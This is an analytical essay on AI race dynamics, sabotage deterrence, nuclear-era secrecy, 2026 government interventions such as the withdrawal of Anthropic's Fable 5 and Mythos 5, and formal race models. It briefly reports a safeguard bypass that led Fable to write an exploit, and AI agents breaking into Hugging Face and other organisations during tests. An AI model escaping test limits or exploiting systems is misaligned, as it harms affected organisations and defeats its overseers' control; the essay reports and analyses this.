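It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop a determined developer, who can restore a copy saved before the damage or rebuild the data centres. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games he had seen, covert sabotage slowed both countries but stopped neither. Delay alone may not deter a country that hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will.

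The nuclear comparison has other problems. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim usually knows who launched it. Training AI, by contrast, is a normal business activity, so a government would have to be very sure of the danger before it bombed a data centre. Even cyber sabotage could be extremely risky, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

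Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative that relies on concealment. The United States could harden its data centres, threaten massive retaliation and make it hard for rivals to judge its progress or choose a target. They call this risky but do not think it obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements. In the illustration, it would lower *q* and increase what an attacker stands to lose, but it could also raise *p*.

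Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Their proposed red line is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They say most projections have this process taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They do not think the line has to be exact. The United States has not specified exactly what would trigger a military response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

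Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not need to work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. Sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim cannot tell who did it. A country that decides to race anyway must spend money on protection, and others can infer something about its intentions from its refusal to accept inspections. Better visibility might also prevent outright war. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start one if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

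This reply works best against critics who blame MAIM for uncertainty that would exist without it, but it does less to show that governments could identify the proposed red line in time. Even METR, with its unusually close access to Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. A foreign intelligence agency would find it harder still to tell when human researchers no longer played an important part. Abecassis prefers earlier limits, either on chip production or on how many chips a country gathers in one place. Breaches of these limits would be easier to detect, but the limits would also hold back useful AI.

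### Why disclosure may alarm a rival

A rival with perfect information about a model still would not know what its owner intends to do with it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They think a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won, so reassuring rivals would serve American interests too.

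A rival may be unsure whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that advantage against the rival. Suppose, again for illustration, that the rival puts these chances at 70%, 80% and 50%, so the chance that all three are true is 28%. If an attack has a 90% chance of success and the other figures stay as before, attacking would avoid an expected loss of about 25, which is less than the 30 the rival would lose by attacking.

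If an American developer announces a breakthrough and the rival raises each of the first two estimates to 90%, the expected loss avoided rises to about 36. Attacking becomes worthwhile, even though the rival has learned nothing bad about American intentions. If credible limits on how the United States could use the system reduced the last estimate to 30%, the figure would fall to about 22. The limits only have to reassure the rival enough that it doesn't conclude an attack is the better choice.

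Such limits are hard to make credible because the promise is about a future in which the United States would be far more powerful. Its leaders might then ignore penalties that seem large today. The current leaders might also leave office or change their minds. In a simple game that Patell and Guest use, an aggressive government would gain *V* from exploiting its advantage and lose *m* for breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. A damaged reputation may not be a large enough penalty if *V* is close to the value of world domination.

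Spending money in advance to prove good intentions does not solve this problem. An aggressive government would also pay to avoid being attacked, and the money would be gone whether or not it later kept its word. The government has to face a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. One of the paper's more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

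More conventional measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide how AI models behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Patell and Guest think several of these together might reassure a rival that is still uncertain. A government could in principle go further and guarantee that its systems were unable or unwilling to help with such an attack. But to trust that guarantee, a rival would have to check the systems it knew about and be sure there were no others. A secret project would undermine this assurance even if its owners meant no harm.

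Steps meant to reassure a rival can also frighten it. If the United States announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, other governments might conclude that it would soon have such weapons. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this could intensify the race or even provoke an attack, but they think the benefits probably outweigh the danger because new rules would be weak evidence of a decisive weapon.

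Hendrycks and Khoja are less hopeful, and say that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. This objection is strongest once a decisive advantage is near and certain. Restraint is more likely to work earlier, while rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible and have less reason to risk a war.

A private developer can provide only part of this reassurance. It can disclose a model and restrict its customers, but it cannot bind its government. Foreign officials may not distinguish between the developer and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power, although a company had built it.

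### What happened with the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of scientists having to decide whether to conceal a dangerous discovery from rival states. Early in 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms. In February he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris, to withhold results on this question.

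Szilard and his colleagues delayed their papers, but Joliot-Curie's team published in March that splitting uranium released neutrons, and in April estimated how many. Two days after the April paper appeared, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive. Publication had made the idea look more promising, but secrecy might not have delayed it for long, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission.

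American physicists organised voluntary censorship in 1940. The results they withheld included measurements showing that very pure graphite could help run a nuclear reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water made in occupied Norway. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered, but the American measurements might have corrected it if they had been published.

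The lack of publications was also evidence of a secret project. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through Western journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make. He found none, and saw that leading researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April, urging him to start a Soviet project. Flyorov learned nothing about how to build a bomb, but he correctly guessed that it was worth trying.

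It is hard to say how much his letter changed, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British research since the autumn of 1941. The Soviet government restarted its own work in September 1942. Spies later supplied the details that the journals lacked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and their first bomb in 1949 closely copied that design.

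Most members of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, even though they were funding it. Harry Truman received a full account only after he became president in April 1945. The secrecy worked better against Germany, whose captured physicists were astonished to hear about Hiroshima. But Germany had no practical way to attack the main American sites, so we cannot tell from this whether secrecy would have prevented an attack.

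The Allies did attack the German nuclear project. They knew the Vemork plant in Norway was making heavy water, but they did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. A first raid in November 1942 failed when the soldiers' gliders crashed. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment and destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The plant was working again within months, and American bombers struck it in November 1943. In February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water, killing 18 people.

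These attacks helped deny Germany enough heavy water for a working reactor, but only because the Allies kept attacking. The fear behind them was also exaggerated. By 1942 the German army had given up hope of building a bomb in time for the war, but Allied investigators didn't find good evidence of how little the Germans had achieved until late 1944. The project resembled the suspected one in the table in that the Allies knew its location but not its purpose or progress.

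After the Second World War, governments considered preventive attacks more often than they carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. Secrecy may have helped protect the Soviet Union, since in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought a Soviet bomb most likely in mid-1953. But Washington had known for years that the Soviets were trying to build one, and the danger of another major war was reason enough not to attack.

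### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The sabotage in Norway did not risk starting a war, because the Allies and Germany were already at war. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime could start a war between nuclear powers. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres during an existing conflict and knocked some American military capabilities offline. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but they are little evidence of whether a government would attack one in peacetime to prevent a future model from being developed.

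AI models are harder to eliminate by sabotage than the heavy water supply for Germany's wartime nuclear programme, which came mainly from one plant and could not be copied. A developer can back up a model's weights, and even a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a single portable drive. Destroying a data centre could interrupt training or leave too few chips to run many copies, but it would not destroy a finished model that was backed up elsewhere. A rival would therefore have to attack early, when it had the least evidence of what the project could do.

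Stolen information is also more useful in AI than it was for nuclear weapons. After Fuchs passed on the bomb's design, the Soviets still needed years to obtain uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A government that steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as it has suitable chips. Theft is therefore an alternative to sabotage, because having the same model would remove much of the other country's lead.

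An AI project's success is also harder to recognise than a nuclear project's. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and within weeks the US government knew that it no longer had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. A model that had learned to design weapons or improve itself would leave no comparable trace. Intelligence agencies can monitor electricity use and chip deliveries, but these indicate a project's size better than its abilities.

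Flyorov could learn from silence because physicists had published freely and had little other reason to stop all at once. AI companies routinely withhold research from competitors, so if a laboratory stopped publishing on a topic, a foreign analyst could not easily tell whether it had found a weapon or a profitable product.

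## How have governments intervened after developers announced dangerous capabilities?

An AI project can face interference from its own government as well as from rival states. In 2026 the heaviest interference with American developers came from the US government, which asked for early access to their models, objected to one company's choice of customers and forced that company to withdraw two models worldwide. European and Chinese officials also acted, but had not forced a comparable withdrawal by early December.

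### From the Mythos announcement to the June order

In the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the model's cyber risks, according to RTÉ. On 17 April Anthropic's Dario Amodei went to the White House. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration wanted wider access to the model. Yet less than two weeks later the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access, partly on security grounds. Officials may have wanted the model for government work while worrying about its spread elsewhere. During these weeks they relied on persuasion and issued no legal order.

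President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order Trump signed on 2 June was a scaled-back version, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The stated aims were to protect American computer systems and to stop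 adversaries from stealing American technology. One clause ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence for releasing AI models.

Most major American developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order mainly brought in more agencies.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

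At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 was released publicly, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

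Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

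The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved American organisations for now. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also offered staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for government research.

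### Why did Commerce act?

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the threat.

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a report from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts of what followed. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were a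 last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that revealed minor flaws.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and every one could write the same exploit. The company stood to benefit from this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, the Amazon report showed that Fable's safeguards could fail, but not that the failure gave anyone a new ability. Officials may still have worried that the next bypass would be worse.

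Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, defended the decision before Congress in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the department's AI testing centre carries out such evaluations, and confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. Anthropic says the same centre later tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although a strong safeguard can still fail in the one case that officials fear.

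Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic had refused to give the military unconditional use of its models, and in March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. But a trusted company had just reported a bypass for Fable, and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. The public evidence doesn't show whether officials acted out of real security fears, hostility towards Anthropic, or both.

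### Is answering a prompt an export?

The US Commerce Department normally publishes lists of goods and technologies that need an export licence. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, from a regulation, allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. The second power fits the order poorly because the order covered every foreigner, including Canadian office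 workers and Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, since the weights never leave its computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked the power to control it.

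The Commerce Department could argue that access amounts to a transfer because foreign laboratories can distil the model, using its answers to train their own. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, with much work, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

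Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published the day after Rozenshtein's article, covered the two models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the legal question was still open when Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If the courts side with the customer, the government could still try to stop exports of model weights, but it would probably need a new law to cut off foreign users of a hosted model.

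### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launching it on 26 June, and restricted the launch at the government's request, without a legal order. According to DW, officials feared that foreign militaries or intelligence services would use advanced models to exploit software flaws. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

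On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI confirmed that it would go ahead the next day. A White House official objected to this description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

The policy analyst Adam Conner disagrees, and calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had set out the reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence, but OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the government shutting down a competitor's models. A company that has just seen that happen may not feel free to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What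 Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of the restricted launch.

OpenAI had safety reasons for a phased release. It said that tests could not capture every way someone might use the model and that it wanted to see how its safeguards worked in practice. But Sam Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch until the government asked for a limited one, so the request seems to have changed the outcome.

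Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for Conner's reading. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI did not need a licence in the ordinary sense, because the law did not require it to get permission. But a company that expects the government to shut down its model for ignoring a request is in nearly the same position as one that needs a licence.

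It is less clear how far this system extended after July. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner asks which models it covers, who may read it, and whether developers may still share models with other governments. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that officials should review dangerous models before release but wants them to publish the threshold for a review. The US government did this for decades with encryption, publishing the key lengths its rules covered while keeping its assessment methods secret.

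### Inquiries in Europe and draft controls in China

European regulators responded more to accidents than to announced capabilities. Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests meant to be simulations. In October the European Commission asked both companies about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments.

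Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The legal basis is the AI Act, which lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

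The companies could invoke the Act's exemption for research and testing. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but considers that they apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the European market, as it says happened with Hugging Face. The Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. No court has yet had to decide whether the exemption covers such an escape.

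China issued draft export controls on AI technology in October 2026. They would exempt technology that is already public, which is practical, since licensing could not retrieve weights that foreigners have already downloaded. The controls would then apply mainly to technology that Chinese developers have not released, which might give a company that wanted to avoid them a reason to publish.

### Did disclosure bring the intervention on?

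The order of events somewhat supports the view that announcing a danger invites state control. Anthropic described Mythos as dangerous in April. By mid-June the administration had opposed its expansion plan, set up a route for early government access and forced two models offline. Two days before the shutdown, Amodei had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat that frontier models pose to national security, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

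The administration did not compel Anthropic to do anything during the nine weeks when the public knew about Mythos Preview but only approved partners could use it. It acted three days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, and after Amazon reported a failed safeguard. The announcement of Mythos Preview probably explains much of the government's attention, including the executive order of 2 June, but the release of Fable 5 and Amazon's report better explain the shutdown.

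If many older models could write the exploit that Amazon obtained from Fable, officials may also have been alarmed partly because of what Anthropic had told them about Mythos. They might not have noticed the same exploit from an unremarkable model. It is unclear from the letter whether Anthropic's statements had this effect.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and the restriction at the same time, so the public announcement cannot have caused the restriction. Officials had learned about the model privately. A developer that wants to avoid government control would therefore have to hide its capabilities from the government as well as the public.

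Other commentators see the interventions as legitimate oversight, or at least an attempt at it. Mythos could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and a company should not be the only judge of whether its safeguards are good enough. Conner concedes that the June order may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. Even Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

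The June order did not meet that standard. Commerce gave few reasons, consulted no other department formally and negotiated the terms of Fable's return in private. The danger may have been real, but these faults make it impossible for outsiders to check. The request to OpenAI was milder and left the company formally free to refuse, though it was no more transparent. The European inquiries have a clearer basis in published law and follow from events that the companies admit.

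The American government would probably have learned about these capabilities without any public announcement. Anthropic was already discussing Mythos with officials around the time of its launch. American and British testers had examined Fable 5 before its release, as CEPA points out. Bessent and others reportedly learned of the bypass from Amazon's chief executive, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

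Most of these channels depended on a company choosing to disclose. The testing agreements were voluntary, and Kessler's tools can't be used on a model the government doesn't know about. The record of 2026 therefore suggests that *public* silence would have given the developers little freedom. It doesn't show how long a company could have hidden a model from officials, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried to hide these models.

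In the European cases, regulators might have heard about the July break-in anyway, because Hugging Face had its own records of it. It is less clear that anyone would have traced the other three intrusions to Claude if Anthropic had kept quiet. A company that faces a fine after reporting its own accidents may report fewer of them, unless regulators treat concealment much more harshly.

### Slowing the spread and choosing who gets access

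A government can quickly slow the spread of a hosted model. For nineteen days, nobody could misuse Fable 5 through its normal service or collect its answers to train a copy. Anthropic used the time to train a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The security gain was probably modest, since attackers could have found the same flaws with other models. Meanwhile, the organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it for at least two weeks.

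Export controls are much less effective once a developer has published a model's weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still help, but only at certain chokepoints. The June order could not have prevented Zhipu from releasing GLM-5.3 in August. Government intervention therefore has the most effect on developers that can still recall their models, and hardly any on foreign competitors that have released their weights.

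The same power lets officials decide who benefits. Lutnick could add an organisation to the Mythos list or remove it without publishing a reason. Conner imagines an administration giving the newest models to the Republican National Committee before an election and not to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while the president's family invests in its competitor. There is no public evidence that either has happened. But a company that hopes to be on the next list has reason to avoid offending the officials who write it, even if those officials never ask for anything.

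The June order gave foreign customers another reason to worry, because it treated allies and adversaries alike. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it was not a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europeans. That is probably right, since the order covered all foreigners and Americans lost access too, but a European hospital using the model would still have lost it. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that such restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

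Since the leading Chinese models have open weights, an American restriction meant to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners could help those abilities spread. The number of organisations that switched because of the June order is unknown.

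## Is a race safer when competitors know each other's capabilities?

Competitors, like governments, respond when a developer reveals how strong its AI systems are. A company that learns it is only just ahead may skip safety tests to stay there, while one that learns it has a large lead can take its time. Researchers have built formal models to work out which response matters more. Most of these models assume a safety-performance trade-off, in which a developer cannot use the same time, staff and computing power to make a system both safer and stronger.

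### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which here means its skill at building AI, not what its AI can do. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

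The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so μ measures how much capability matters relative to recklessness. If μ is 10, capabilities usually differ by several points and recklessness rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

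Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know.

When no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *es*, the difference between winning and letting an equally careful rival win. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

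When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has little to lose by cutting corners, because it would rarely win otherwise. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more reason to be careful. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). The most capable team still wins, so the danger is greatest when even the best team is weak.

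When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its capability lead, Δ, over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most careful the leader can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If the teams are almost tied, the leader takes almost no precautions.

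On average, the best of *n* teams has a capability of *n*μ/(*n* + 1) and leads the second-best by μ/(*n* + 1). Substituting these averages into the expressions for the safety levels gives the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
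| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

These formulas hold as long as no safety level would go above 1. When everyone's capability is public and μ is greater than *e*, some leads are larger than the leader needs for complete safety. The surplus can't reduce the risk any further, so the probability of disaster is higher than the formula gives by (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ].

### Two worked examples

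The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams. In the first example they are bitter rivals and skill matters a good deal. In the second they are less hostile, but recklessness matters more than skill.

| What teams know | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| Their own capability | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| Everyone's capability | 5/12 | 2/3 |

In the first example, public information is the most dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the winner's average capability is 4/3 and its average safety is half that, 2/3. When everything is public, the average lead is also 2/3, which would give the same average safety if safety had no upper limit. But a team cannot be more than completely safe, so in the quarter of races where the lead is greater than 1, the excess adds no safety to offset the close races, in which the leader takes few precautions.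 The risk is therefore 1/12 higher.

In the second example, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. With public capabilities, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety for a given lead, because the second team minds losing less and the leader can be more careful without tempting it to try to overtake. When teams know only their own capabilities, halving enmity raises safety by just a third. Lower enmity leads strong teams to give up more of their advantage for safety, which brings the teams' scores closer together. A team can then overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety, which partly cancels the benefit of lower enmity.

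Even at a lower enmity of *e* = 0.5, public information is safer only until the importance of skill, μ, reaches about 1.67. As μ rises, the risk falls faster with private information, because a disaster then requires both teams to be weak, while with public information they only need to be close in skill. At *e* = 1 and μ = 4, the risk is 8% with private information and 23% with public information.

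Reducing enmity can lower the risk more than hiding capabilities. If the rivals in the first example became half as hostile, the risk with public information would fall from 42% to 23%. Keeping capabilities private instead would reduce it only to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

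Complete ignorance is the safest case in both examples, but it is no longer realistic. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described 2013 quite well, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now test their models constantly, so their practical choice is whether to share the results.

### When luck also decides who wins

In the model so far, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They consider two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and let luck affect the result. If a state's score is *d* points above its rival's, it wins with probability

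1 / [1 + exp(−*md*)],

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 each state has an even chance whatever it does. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Two equally capable states that know they are tied would take no precautions without luck, but luck makes them more careful. Near a tie, a state that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by ε*m*/4, and each extra win is worth *es*. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of *s* = 2/(*em*). With *e* = 1, tied states are completely safe if *m* is 2 or less, choose a safety level of a third if *m* is 6, and choose a tenth if *m* is 20.

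Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting safety is unlikely to change the winner. States that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, states gain little from cutting safety even in a close race, so disclosure does more good than harm. When the race is highly decisive, the danger from close races can outweigh the benefit.

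In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information became riskier than private information only when decisiveness (*m*) exceeded 6. But high decisiveness does not always make disclosure riskier. In the second worked example, luck plays no part and disclosure is still safer. With the simulation's values, the formulas without luck give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is public or private. Disclosure therefore increases the risk only if the race is decisive, and then only for some combinations of enmity and skill.

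Emery-Xu and colleagues also model harm caused by the loser, since a state may run dangerous tests before losing. They replace the winner's safety with a weighted average, γ times the winner's safety plus 1 − γ times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1. Giving the loser's safety more weight increases the danger, whatever the states know. Each state benefits less from its own caution, so it has less reason to be careful. The loser is also more likely to be the weaker state, which tends to take more risks.

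Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference extra effort would make. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge helps most early in a race or in a new field. Private knowledge may be safer near the end of a race or in a well-understood field.

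### What happened in earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with several Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the country built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that build-up.

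The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated that it could put a satellite into orbit when it launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans, who were close behind, launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

The authors chose these cases to illustrate the theory and did not measure how far anyone cut safety. Still, the missile case shows that an announcement can mislead rivals, since Khrushchev's boast left the Americans with a worse idea of the true gap. An AI developer that exaggerates its results could cause the same mistake, so it matters whether outsiders can check its claims.

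### How well does AI fit?

AI has several leading competitors, and the gaps between them are usually small. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's general capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead lasted only a little over three months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's main index. In the two race models, rivals are most tempted to cut safety when they know they are this close.

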